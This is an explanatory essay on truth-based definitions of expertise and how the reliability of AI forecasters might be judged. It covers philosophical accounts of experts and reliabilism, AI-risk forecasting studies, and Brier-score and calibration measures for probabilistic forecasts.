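# Defining experts by their reliability, and whether forecasters of AI can be shown to be reliable

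## What does it mean to judge forecasters of AI by their reliability?

On a veritistic, or truth-based, account of expertise, an expert in a domain is someone whose beliefs about it are more often true than other people's. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) are a hard case for such accounts. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and another puts it at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. A listener who knows little about AI has to decide which forecaster to believe.

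Both figures are real, but each is the median of a group of eleven people, not one person's opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the experiment that produced them in April and May 2023. The "concerned" group consisted of domain experts, which in forecasting studies means people recruited for their knowledge of the subject. Nine of the eleven "skeptics" were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The two sides read, wrote and argued on video calls for eight weeks, and they could summarise each other's arguments well. Yet the skeptics' median moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant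 31, so someone with only an afternoon is unlikely to settle the matter by going through the arguments alone.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the term "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom", as suddenly mainstream, and cites an estimate of more than 10% from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) sets a 25% estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, beside a median of 2% by 2050 from a panel of experts. The Institute gives Amodei's figure as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, while the panel considered any AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people. Extinction is the narrower event, so if the time spans are comparable, the disagreement is wider than it looks.

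### Belief, credence and reliability

A belief, in the plain sense, is all-or-nothing. Someone who believes that a toadstool is poisonous is either right or wrong. A person's truth-ratio in a domain is the share of their beliefs about it that are true. Someone with 200 beliefs about toadstools, 170 of them true, has a truth-ratio of 0.85. Reliability is the tendency to produce true beliefs, and a good truth-ratio is only evidence of it. A gambler who calls five coin tosses correctly by luck has a perfect truth-ratio for those tosses without being reliable.

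Philosophers apply the term "reliable" to processes as well as people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) distinguishes two ways to understand the reliability of a process. On the frequency reading, a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces in the actual world are true. The propensity reading also counts the beliefs it would produce in other possible circumstances. The difference matters for forecasters because we can observe only one course of history, in which a sound method can do badly for a decade by chance.

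Most forecasters of AI state credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1, rather than all-or-nothing beliefs. A credence of 0.2 in a catastrophe is neither true nor false, whether or not the catastrophe happens. As Tang (2025) explains in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, this is a problem for a standard based on true beliefs, because a process that produced truths only 60% of the time would count as unreliable, yet a credence of 0.6 may be exactly the right one to have. The usual remedy is to compare many probabilities with many outcomes. On this approach, a weather forecaster does well if rain falls on about 80% of the days for which the forecast was 80%, a match known as calibration.

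Reliabilism is the view that reliability is what makes a belief justified, or turns a true belief into knowledge. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave an early version in a short note of 1929, where he wrote that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and "obtained by a reliable process". Tang shows that Ramsey had gone further three years earlier, in the paper "Truth and Probability". There Ramsey imagines a person who habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, and asks what degree of confidence would be best for this person to have. His answer is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome, so if 70 in 100 are, the best degree of confidence is 0.7. On this view, a single opinion can be praised only for being true, and whether it is reasonable depends on how well the habit that produced it does over many cases.

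Reliabilism became a major position in philosophy with Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman started from the observation that a belief's causes affect whether it is justified. Suppose Arthur accepts premises from which a conclusion follows, but believes the conclusion only because he hopes it is true. His belief is unjustified because it isn't based on the good grounds he has. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if the process that caused it produces a high proportion of true beliefs. The theory leaves the threshold vague, though it must be well above one half.

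A forecaster can be in Arthur's position. Two people may look at the same data on AI progress and publish the same predicted date, one using a method that tends to get dates right and the other out of hope or dread. A reader can't tell from the forecast alone which of them used the reliable method.

### Being an expert and telling who is one

Goldman later extended the concern with truth from beliefs to people. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) defines an expert partly by the true and false beliefs the person holds in a domain, and distinguishes this from reputation. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not they are one. What makes someone an expert is therefore a separate question from how others can tell.

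A listener can know what an expert is without knowing how to identify one. They may be sure that the better expert on AI risk is whoever has more true beliefs about it, but be unable to count those beliefs because they lack the knowledge to tell which are true. Goldman finds this problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one.

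Goldman's own version has a novice facing two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to judge the experts by. A juror who hears two eyewitnesses is in a similar position, and the juror is not helpless: it is possible to find out whether a witness was at the scene, and how good the witness's eyesight is, without having seen the crime. Looking for checks of this kind on intellectual experts, Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

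- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' past track records

Most of these give little help in choosing between the 20% and the 0.12%. Much of an expert's argument rests on claims that a novice cannot check, and in the 2023 experiment the two groups disagreed about how much weight a theoretical argument with many steps deserves. Counting the experts on each side can mislead if their views are not independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to the testimony of one. There is reason for caution here too, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that, for both groups, one highly informative sign of where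 their own views would go was whether their peers changed their minds. Credentials support both sides, since one group knew the subject and the other consisted mostly of people with a record of forecasting well.

The remaining two of the five are interests and track records. Interests can discredit a witness but cannot show that anyone is right. Only a track record bears directly on how often someone has been right, which is what the truth-based definition is about, and its value depends on what it records.

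### Who forecasts AI

Machine-learning researchers are the largest group whose forecasts have appeared in print. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published in leading AI venues. The case for listening to these researchers is that they know the technical work directly. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines able to outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked. The two descriptions sound similar, so the 69-year gap gives reason to doubt that either date reflects a settled opinion.

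Superforecasters have proven skill at forecasting but no special knowledge of AI. They took part alongside domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as having different claims to knowledge about humanity's future. The superforecasters' claim is based on their accuracy over short periods. Superforecasters now also serve on the Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), where they answer new questions every month alongside AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

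Other forecasters build quantitative models or write scenarios. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020 estimated when the available computing power would match certain reference points, such as the computational capacity of the human brain, and arrived at a median of about 2050 for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project publishes both models and scenarios. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its original model used measurements of how long a coding task AI can handle to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Quantitative models make their assumptions explicit, so a critic can reject one assumption and recalculate, which isn't possible with a survey answer.

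The last large group is the crowds on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold. These platforms pool many people's predictions, and some reward accuracy with scores or money. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, was about 2070, and that by early 2026 it was about 2033. They add that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, because a question that strangers bet on needs an answer everyone can verify.

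AI systems that make forecasts have recently joined these groups. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard where an ensemble of language models estimates the probability of catastrophes. A listener has the same reason to ask about these systems' reliability as about a person's.

### When the questions resolve

A forecasting question resolves when its answer becomes known by an agreed criterion. Questions about AI vary enormously in how long they take to resolve.

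Some forecasts about AI resolve within months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of expert human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In the survey behind the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which ran from 20 April to 11 May, panellists forecast the longest such task that any model would manage by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasts of benchmark scores can generally be checked this soon, so Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* could compare forecasts for 2025 with the results almost as soon as the year ended.

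Questions about AI's effects on society take years to resolve, because a technology has to spread before it changes employment. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electrification in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, though they expect software to spread faster. Questions about government action can resolve sooner, but how they resolve depends heavily on their wording. LEAP panellists gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the Institute did not count this because the models had already been released.

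A third kind of question takes decades to resolve, such as whether humanity will go extinct by 2100. Someone aged thirty who answers today would be over a hundred before "no" could be confirmed, and if the answer is "yes", nobody will be left to score the forecast. AGI may arrive earlier than 2100, but the median LEAP expert expects it in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

Other questions never resolve because they concern what would have happened under different circumstances. Nobody can observe how many jobs a country would have kept under a policy it rejected. Conditional forecasts have the same problem. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would be involved in a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports expert medians of 2% and 10%. At most one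 of these assumptions can turn out to be true, so at least one of the two forecasts can never be checked. Yet someone deciding whether to slow AI down would most like to know how much the two differ. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask more conditional questions because a government cannot tell from an unconditional probability whether its own actions would change it. Following that advice would make forecasts more useful, but some of them could never be checked.

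The truth-based standard requires outcomes, and there are none yet for the questions that matter most. Sarma and colleagues observe that even researchers who know AI systems well necessarily lack a track record of predicting AGI. Forecasters do have track records on questions that resolve quickly, but so far the main rivals have done about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. Most of the short-term questions from the 2023 experiment will resolve in 2030. The Institute asks whether people should trust one side's estimate for 2100, and how much, if that side turns out to have been mostly right about AI in 2030, but it leaves the question open.

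## How can expertise be defined by true and false beliefs?

Being mostly right about AI in 2030 could mean having many true beliefs about it, having few false ones, or having a high proportion of true ones. A person can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the choice affects who counts as an expert. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of expertise based on such measures. Critics have usually responded by imagining someone who meets the definition but plainly isn't an expert, or an expert who doesn't meet it.

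To compare these cases, suppose that a domain consists of 100 equally important yes-or-no questions and that someone has the right answers. The typical person has an opinion on only 35 of the questions. Ana is a careful specialist. Ben believes whatever he hears, so he has an opinion on everything. Cleo doubts nearly everything and has formed only two beliefs. Dora is an active researcher who takes a position on most questions, including hard ones.

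| | True beliefs | False beliefs | No belief | Truth-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 20 | 15 | 65 | 57% |
| Ana | 70 | 10 | 20 | 88% |
| Ben | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Cleo | 2 | 0 | 98 | 100% |
| Dora | 70 | 20 | 10 | 78% |

### Counting truths and errors

The simplest definition of an expert is someone who has more true beliefs about a domain than most people. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, attributes this view to the philosopher David Coady and labels it VA1, the first of four veritistic accounts. Under this definition, Ana and Dora count as experts and Cleo does not, as it should be. But Ben also counts, because he has 60 true beliefs to the typical person's 20, even though he has 40 false ones. Someone who answered all 100 questions by tossing a coin, and believed the results, could expect about 50 true beliefs and would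 also count as an expert.

Grundmann points out that critical people reject some truths along with the falsehoods when they examine what they hear, so a gullible person can end up with more truths while being less competent. He also objects that if Ben's neighbours are sceptical and know that he is gullible, VA1 would require them to recognise him as an expert, even though they have no good reason to take his word for anything.

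A definition of expertise therefore has to count errors as well. In 2001, Goldman proposed, as a first pass, that experts have more true beliefs "and/or fewer beliefs in false propositions" than most people, or preferably than the vast majority. Grundmann calls this definition VA2 and considers its "or" and "and" readings separately.

If the definition uses "or", having fewer false beliefs is enough, so Cleo counts as an expert because she has none. Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* describes a herbalist who suspends judgement on everything to do with conventional medical experiments. She therefore has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer treatment, while the oncologists testing it may have several. But a patient who wanted to know its side effects would do better to ask the oncologists.

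If the word is "and", Dora is not an expert, because although she has as many true beliefs as Ana, her 20 errors exceed the typical person's 15. The typical person makes fewer errors only because they have fewer opinions. At the same rate of error, they would have made about 39 errors on the 90 questions that Dora answered. Croce observes that someone who proposes a new theory may well hold more false beliefs about the subject than people who take no interest in it. The "and" version also makes a person's expertise depend on how much interest other people take in the subject. If the public lost interest and the typical person came to hold only five false beliefs, Ana, with ten, would stop being an expert even though her own beliefs had not changed.

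Goldman nevertheless chose "and" in his 2018 paper "Expertise". He writes, as quoted by Croce, that an expert has more true beliefs (or high credences) than most people and fewer false ones, and that the absolute number of the expert's true beliefs is "very substantial". This definition doesn't resolve Dora's case. In a footnote that Croce also quotes, Goldman mentions the alternative of requiring a comparatively high ratio of true to false beliefs.

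A ratio is fairer to Dora, since 78% of her beliefs are true against the typical person's 57%. It also fits the rough idea that an expert's beliefs are more often true than other people's. But Cleo's truth-ratio is perfect. Suppose this isn't luck, and Cleo never believes anything without proof. She would then be completely reliable but still have no answer to the other 98 questions. A forecaster of AI could build the same kind of record by predicting only outcomes that are almost certain.

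### Reliability together with power

Cleo lacks power, the ability to form many true beliefs in a domain. Grundmann takes this term from Goldman's earlier work and combines power with reliability in his third definition, VA3. He calls the combination "objectual competence", the ability to reliably form many beliefs about a domain, and defines an expert as someone who has more of it than the majority. Cleo is therefore not an expert under VA3, but Dora is, because she has more power and reliability than the typical person.

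Unfortunately, Ben also passes, because his 60% is slightly better than the typical person's 57% and he has three times as many true beliefs. Grundmann recognizes that where most people are extremely incompetent, someone a little better may still be wrong more often than right, and that nobody should defer to such a person. His final version, VA4, therefore adds that an expert must be "sufficiently competent", a condition that Coady thinks unnecessary. VA4 also ties expertise to a time, so Ptolemy can count as an expert astronomer in his own day even though schoolchildren now know things about the solar system that he didn't.

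Grundmann gives no figure for sufficient competence, and the verdict on Ben depends on it entirely. He fails if the required truth-ratio is above 60%. If it is above 78%, Dora fails too. With the typical person standing in for the majority, the definitions give these results:

| An expert has ... | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more true beliefs than most (VA1) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
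| more true or fewer false beliefs (VA2 with "or") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| more true and fewer false beliefs (VA2 with "and") | Yes | No | No | No |
| a higher truth-ratio than most | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| more reliability and power than most (VA3) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| the same, with a required truth-ratio of, say, 70% (VA4) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only VA4 counts Ana and Dora, and nobody else, as experts, but it doesn't specify how to weigh reliability against power. This matters when a listener has to choose between two people who both qualify. Suppose Ana has a rival with 85 true beliefs and 15 false ones, who is more powerful but slightly less reliable, at 85% to Ana's 88%. If each true belief earns one point and each false belief loses *c* points, Ana scores 70 − 10*c* and her rival scores 85 − 15*c*. Their scores are equal when *c* is 3. Ana is therefore the better expert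 for someone who thinks an error is more than three times as bad as a true belief is good, and her rival is better for someone who minds errors less. The concept of truth doesn't determine how much weight errors should get.

All these tallies also assume that someone can tell which beliefs are true. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies to Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik, who reject truth-based accounts because they think there is no impartial standpoint from which to judge whether an expert's claims are true. They conclude that nobody has an expert's authority without the public's trust. Watson answers that a person with a better view of something is in a better position to describe it even if nobody believes them, as nobody believed Cassandra.

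The reply successfully defends the definition, but it doesn't help a listener apply the definition to claims about AI in 2100. Watson thinks that the best available guide is the considered agreement of independent specialists, reached over a long period, and that other people should suspend judgement when those specialists disagree.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the debate

A single count of true beliefs can also mix two kinds of knowledge that Goldman distinguishes. Primary questions are the ones the subject is about, which for AI risk include whether AI systems will escape human control this century. Secondary questions are about the existing evidence and arguments on the primary questions, and what prominent researchers think of them.

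An expert in Goldman's strong sense has unusually extensive knowledge of both the primary questions in a domain and the secondary questions, which concern the evidence and the competing views. By "knowledge" he means only true belief. He imagines two people with sharply opposed views on the primary questions, one largely right and the other largely wrong. The one who is wrong is not an expert in the strong sense. Some people would object that anyone who thoroughly knows the evidence and the competing views is an expert, and Goldman concedes that this is true in a weak sense of the word. Grundmann sees no need for a second sense. He treats expertise on the literature as expertise in a different and very specific domain.

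A total can hide this difference. Suppose that 70 of the 100 questions are secondary and 30 are primary. A well-read person gets 65 of the secondary questions right and 5 wrong, but only 5 of the primary questions right and 25 wrong. That makes 70 true beliefs and 30 false ones, enough to meet a required truth-ratio of 70%, even though this person is wrong on five out of six questions about the subject itself.

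Someone who can state every published argument about AI risk, and the best reply to each, may therefore be an expert only in the weak sense. The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration knew each other's arguments well and still disagreed. If one side's judgement is better, knowing what the other side thinks is unlikely to be the reason. Weak expertise is also much easier to demonstrate, because anyone can check today whether a person has described a paper correctly, while many of the primary questions about AI risk will stay open for decades.

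The strong sense is also awkward for generalists, because a superforecaster who turned out to be right about AI but knew little of the technical evidence would lack part of what Goldman requires. How serious this is depends on whom the generalists are compared with. The sceptics in the 2023 study, for example, probably came to know more about the debate than most of the public, though not more than most AI researchers.

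### The free rider

VA1 to VA4 don't specify where a person's true beliefs must come from, and Grundmann considers this a fatal flaw. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics and cannot produce a proof, but whose close friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who immediately answers any mathematical question. By asking Andrew, Max can form a true belief about almost any mathematical question, and he is hardly ever wrong. His reliability and power are far greater than most people's, and high enough by any reasonable absolute standard. By VA4 he is therefore an expert mathematician, even though he can't do any complex mathematics himself.

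In a related case from Croce, Denny, a ski instructor with an exceptional memory, memorizes the answers to all 10,000 questions from which a physiology exam draws its 100. He has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people but understands none of them. Goldman's 2001 account does not count Denny as an expert, because it also requires an expert to be able to form true beliefs in answer to new questions, which Denny cannot do.

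Max is harder to exclude, since he can answer new questions by asking Andrew. Goldman allows an expert to find an answer by using "some external apparatus or data-banks", and it is unclear why a database should be acceptable but not a friend. Eder and Brössel, in their encyclopedia entry *Experts*, interpret the requirement more strictly, as excluding people who can only adopt what others believe, because such people cannot contribute to new answers independently.

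Replacing true belief with knowledge doesn't help, because Max gains knowledge from what Andrew tells him. Requiring understanding does exclude Max, because being told that a theorem is true doesn't make anyone understand why it is true. Croce prefers this solution. He thinks an expert understands how the parts of a subject fit together and which of them matter, and has the intellectual virtues needed to advance the subject, such as curiosity and perseverance.

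Grundmann thinks this demands too much. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan found correct solutions to many complex problems without having proofs, and Grundmann regards him as an expert who lacked understanding. Eder and Brössel question the example because Ramanujan's insights, as his Cambridge host G. H. Hardy described them, seem to Eder and Brössel to be a typical case of grasping a subject.

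### Defining experts by their evidence

Grundmann's own proposal is an evidence-linked definition with three conditions. At a given time, an expert in a domain:

- has more evidence bearing on the domain than the majority
- has better skills than the majority for reasoning from that evidence
- is sufficiently competent in the domain on the basis of this evidence and these skills

"Better" in the second condition means more conditionally reliable, that is, more likely to lead from true starting points to true conclusions. Max fails because he cannot reason competently from mathematical evidence, and all his competence comes from Andrew.

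The definition still depends on reliability because of its third condition, competence. Franz Gall, the phrenologist, believed that the shape of a skull reveals a person's character. Even if he had examined more skulls than anyone alive and reasoned about them with great care, he would not have been an expert on character, because the shape of a skull doesn't reveal it. Grundmann also holds that Gall was never an expert, and only the competence condition excludes him.

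The evidence-linked definition therefore doesn't avoid the problem that forecasts about AI pose. A person can show today that they have read more about AI than most people, and perhaps that they reason about it more carefully. An expert in Goldman's weak sense may well meet these first two conditions. The third condition concerns whether such evidence and reasoning lead to true conclusions about the long-term future of AI, which is as uncertain under this definition as under VA4.

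### Replies to the free-rider case

A defender of truth-based accounts could accept that Max is an expert, since a listener who only wants a correct answer loses nothing by asking him instead of Andrew. Goldman's 2018 paper gives this reply some support. According to Croce, it describes an expert as someone with the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve problems in a domain that they couldn't solve on their own. Max has this capacity as long as Andrew is available.

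But being able to help people isn't enough to make someone an expert. Croce mentions a grandmother whose vague knowledge of zoology is enough to teach her grandson how fish breathe, though she isn't an expert on fish. People with knowledge also don't always use it to help. Uygun Tunç (2022), in *We should redefine scientific expertise*, discusses Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who had the knowledge and skill that Goldman's 2001 definition requires. He used them to fabricate data in ways that were hard to detect, and journals later retracted 59 of his papers.

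A more promising question is how far Max differs from recognised experts. Watson remarks that even experts can't learn their whole field first-hand. In *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, Bird and Hills (2024) argue that medicine and science could not function unless experts constantly passed on what others had told them. In one of their cases, a haematologist receives only the conclusion of a routine blood test, because analysing the data herself would waste her time and lead to the same conclusion. She does nothing wrong in telling the patient that he is anaemic. Bird and Hills are writing about what experts may properly assert, not what makes someone an expert, but the case shows that relying on testimony doesn't by itself disqualify anyone as an expert.

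Sarah still differs from Max. When a blood test is hard to interpret, the laboratory sends her the data and she works out the answer, whereas Max can never do the equivalent. Grundmann's claim concerns only people who rely solely on testimony, so he can accept everything that Bird and Hills say about Sarah.

Defenders of truth-based accounts can also answer the free-rider argument by rejecting Grundmann's stipulation, made in two footnotes, that competence need not be to the person's credit. Max counts as competent only because of this stipulation. Without it, an expert would be someone whose own abilities produce many true beliefs in a domain and few false ones. Eder and Brössel similarly think that a track record should include only what a person achieved independently, so adopting Einstein's beliefs would not give someone his record.

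This reply needs some way to tell whose abilities are at work, since every expert relies so much on other people's knowledge. One test is to ask what would happen if a person's informants stopped answering or began to make mistakes. Sarah would work more slowly without her informants, and she would catch some of the laboratory's errors. Max would have no answers without Andrew, and he would repeat every mistake Andrew made.

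With this change, the truth-based definition comes close to the evidence-linked one, since both require reliable results that come from the person's own work. They may still differ over a forecaster who has the ability to get things right reliably through hunches but can't point to any evidence, and might not have any.

### Repeating a crowd's forecast

Forecasting platforms make it easy to be a free rider on the subject of AI. A columnist could look up the median forecast on a platform such as Metaculus every morning and present it as her own opinion. If the crowd is accurate over hundreds of questions about AI, she will be too. She is then an expert on AI by VA4, extended to cover probabilities, but not by the evidence-linked definition or if only her own abilities count.

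The difference doesn't matter to a reader who only wants the number. It matters when the reader has a question that has never been on the platform, such as how a particular bill would change the risk of an accident. The columnist then has no forecast to copy, but someone who makes their own forecasts can at least attempt an estimate.

Bird and Hills describe a NASA manager who is called to testify about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and repeats a colleague's one-line explanation without knowing any of the data behind it. They accept that the committee may feel cheated, because a committee that invites someone to testify expects them to apply their own expertise to the question. A legislature that invited the columnist to testify about AI could make the same complaint, however accurate her figure was, because its members could have looked up the median themselves.

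The columnist may instead be good at judging who forecasts AI well, which is a separate domain. If she chose her source by comparing the records of several platforms, she has true beliefs in that domain. Uygun Tunç recommends first identifying the competence a question calls for, then looking for the person or group that has it. Here, the competence to forecast AI belongs to the crowd, or to the members who work out their own forecasts.

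## How is reliability measured when experts give probabilities?

The definitions of expertise so far rely on counting true and false beliefs, but a forecast of 30% is neither true nor false. Such forecasts therefore have no truth-ratio, including those the columnist copies from Metaculus.

A measure of reliability for probabilities has to take into account the probabilities themselves as well as how often the events happened. Tang shows why in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (2016). Suppose it rains on 90% of days in a city, and someone who knows this has a credence of only 0.51 in rain each day. If it then rains every day for a month, a measure that only counted how often the events happened would give this person a perfect score, the same as a neighbour whose credence was 0.9.

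### Scoring a set of forecasts

The usual method counts an outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and measures the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Averaging these gaps rewards exaggeration, as Dunn explains in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (2015). Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects an average gap of 0.42 if she reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if she reports 1. If the gaps are squared before averaging, she expects 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1, so she no longer gains by exaggerating. A score is called strictly proper if forecasters always expect to do best by reporting exactly what they believe.

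The average squared gap is called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose Emma and Felix forecast ten events, three of which happen. Emma gives each event a probability of 0.3. She is off by 0.7 three times and by 0.3 seven times, so her Brier score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Felix gives 0.75 to four events, including the three that happen, and 0 to the other six. He is off by 0.25 three times and by 0.75 once, so his score is (3 × 0.0625 + 0.5625) / 10 = 0.075.

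Emma and Felix are both perfectly calibrated. Emma gave every event a 30% chance, and 30% of them happened. Felix gave some events a higher chance than others, and of those he gave 75%, 75% happened. Only Felix can tell which events are more likely. Emma could have made her forecasts without reading the questions, as long as she knew that about three in ten such events happen.

The Brier score reflects this difference because it splits into three parts:

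Brier score = base-rate uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a share *b* of the events happen, this uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster. The other two parts require sorting the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between that share and the base rate, averaged in the same way. Felix's discrimination is 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.135.

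Gita sorts the questions into the same two groups as Felix, but she gives a probability of 0.5 to each question in the group of four and 0.2 to each of the other six.

| | Base-rate uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Felix | 0.21 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.075 |
| Gita | 0.21 | 0.049 | 0.135 | 0.124 |

Gita is badly calibrated and still much more accurate than Emma.

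The vocabulary varies between fields. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), which extends this split to every strictly proper score, uses "reliability" for calibration alone. Other writers subtract discrimination from base-rate uncertainty to get a "refinement" score, where lower is better.

### Reliability as calibration

Dunn thinks the forecasters' usage is also right for philosophy, and that the reliability of credences is calibration alone. In his birdwatching example, a blue patch in a tree is a blue jay 95% of the time, and a red patch is a cardinal 70% of the time, because berries are red too. A watcher who has a credence of 0.95 in a jay on seeing blue gets an average Brier score of 0.0475. A credence of 0.7 in a cardinal on seeing red gets 0.21, and a credence of only 0.6 in a jay on seeing blue gets 0.17. If a lower Brier score meant greater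 reliability, the 0.6 response to blue would be more reliable than the 0.7 response to red. Dunn finds this absurd, since 0.7 is the best possible response to a red patch and 0.6 is a poor response to a blue one.

The example compares performance on tasks of unequal difficulty. On blue patches alone, the Brier score ranks the two watchers as Dunn would. But it does show that an average Brier score mixes the quality of a habit with the difficulty of its task, and Dunn wants a measure of the habit. His measure takes four steps:

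1. Collect every proposition to which the process assigns a credence, both in fact and in nearby possible circumstances.
2. Sort them into groups by credence.
3. For each group, square the gap between the credence and the share of propositions that are true.
4. Average the results, weighting each group by its size. A result of 0 means perfect reliability.

The purpose of considering nearby circumstances is to exclude luck. Dunn imagines a professor who lies to every odd-numbered student who asks him a question and tells the others the truth. Jane often asks him questions and, by chance, has always been an even-numbered student. Her record is perfect, but her way of forming beliefs isn't reliable, because she could easily have been one place earlier in the queue.

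Goldman considered measuring reliability by calibration in 1986 but rejected the idea. If 70% of the propositions that Lisa has an opinion about are true, she can become perfectly calibrated by giving each one a probability of 0.7, which hardly makes her reliable. Dunn replies that if the 70% is a coincidence, it won't hold in nearby circumstances, so Lisa scores lower on his measure.

This reply doesn't cover someone who gives 0.5 to every proposition and to its negation. Exactly one of each pair is true, so half of the propositions are true and this person is perfectly calibrated in all circumstances. Dunn accepts this result. He compares the person to someone who sees a tiger charge and believes only that there either is or isn't a tiger, a belief that is useless but not unreliable.

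### Matching the evidence

Reliabilists closely connect justification with reliability, and Tang argues that calibration isn't enough to make a credence justified. Suppose a forecaster knows that it rains on 20% of days and announces a 20% chance every morning without looking at the latest data. She is calibrated, but if the data point strongly to rain today, a credence of 0.2 is not justified.

Tang's own proposal refers to the grounds of a credence, meaning the experiences, memories or other mental states that it rests on. A credence of *x* in a proposition is justified if it meets two conditions:

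- Given the ground on which the credence rests, the objective probability of the proposition is about *x*.
- The person has no more inclusive ground that makes the probability something else.

Someone who seems to see an elephant may have good grounds for a high credence that one is there. But if he also remembers taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants, the experience and the memory together make the probability low, so his high credence is unjustified.

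Tang uses "objective probability" to mean a hypothetical frequency, which is how often propositions would be true in similar cases where the person formed the credence on the same kind of ground. Physical chance would not work because, on some prominent views, every chance in a deterministic universe is 0 or 1, so no credence in between could match one. Tang also describes Jack, who knowingly tells the truth 60% of the time and knowingly lies the rest of the time. A credence of 0.6 in each of his statements seems right, even if the chance that each is true was already 0 or 1.

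Hypothetical frequencies can also apply to events that happen only once. For example, Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809, and forms a credence of 0.9. Her teacher says other things about Darwin too, and if about 90% of what Ida comes to believe in this way is true, her credence may well be justified. Similarly, a forecast of AGI's arrival would have to be judged by how often the forecaster's other conclusions, reached in a similar way, are true. Whether the forecaster counts as reliable can then depend on which conclusions count as similar.

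### Why a match is worth having

Pettigrew, in *What is justified credence?* (2018), argues that Dunn and Tang reach the same view in different ways. Dunn does not claim that a credence is justified whenever the process that produces it is reliable, so Pettigrew adds that claim. He also defines the process narrowly, as forming a particular credence in a particular proposition on a particular ground. Such a process produces only one credence, so it is calibrated if that credence matches how often the proposition is true in nearby cases where the person has that ground. This frequency is roughly what Tang calls the objective probability.

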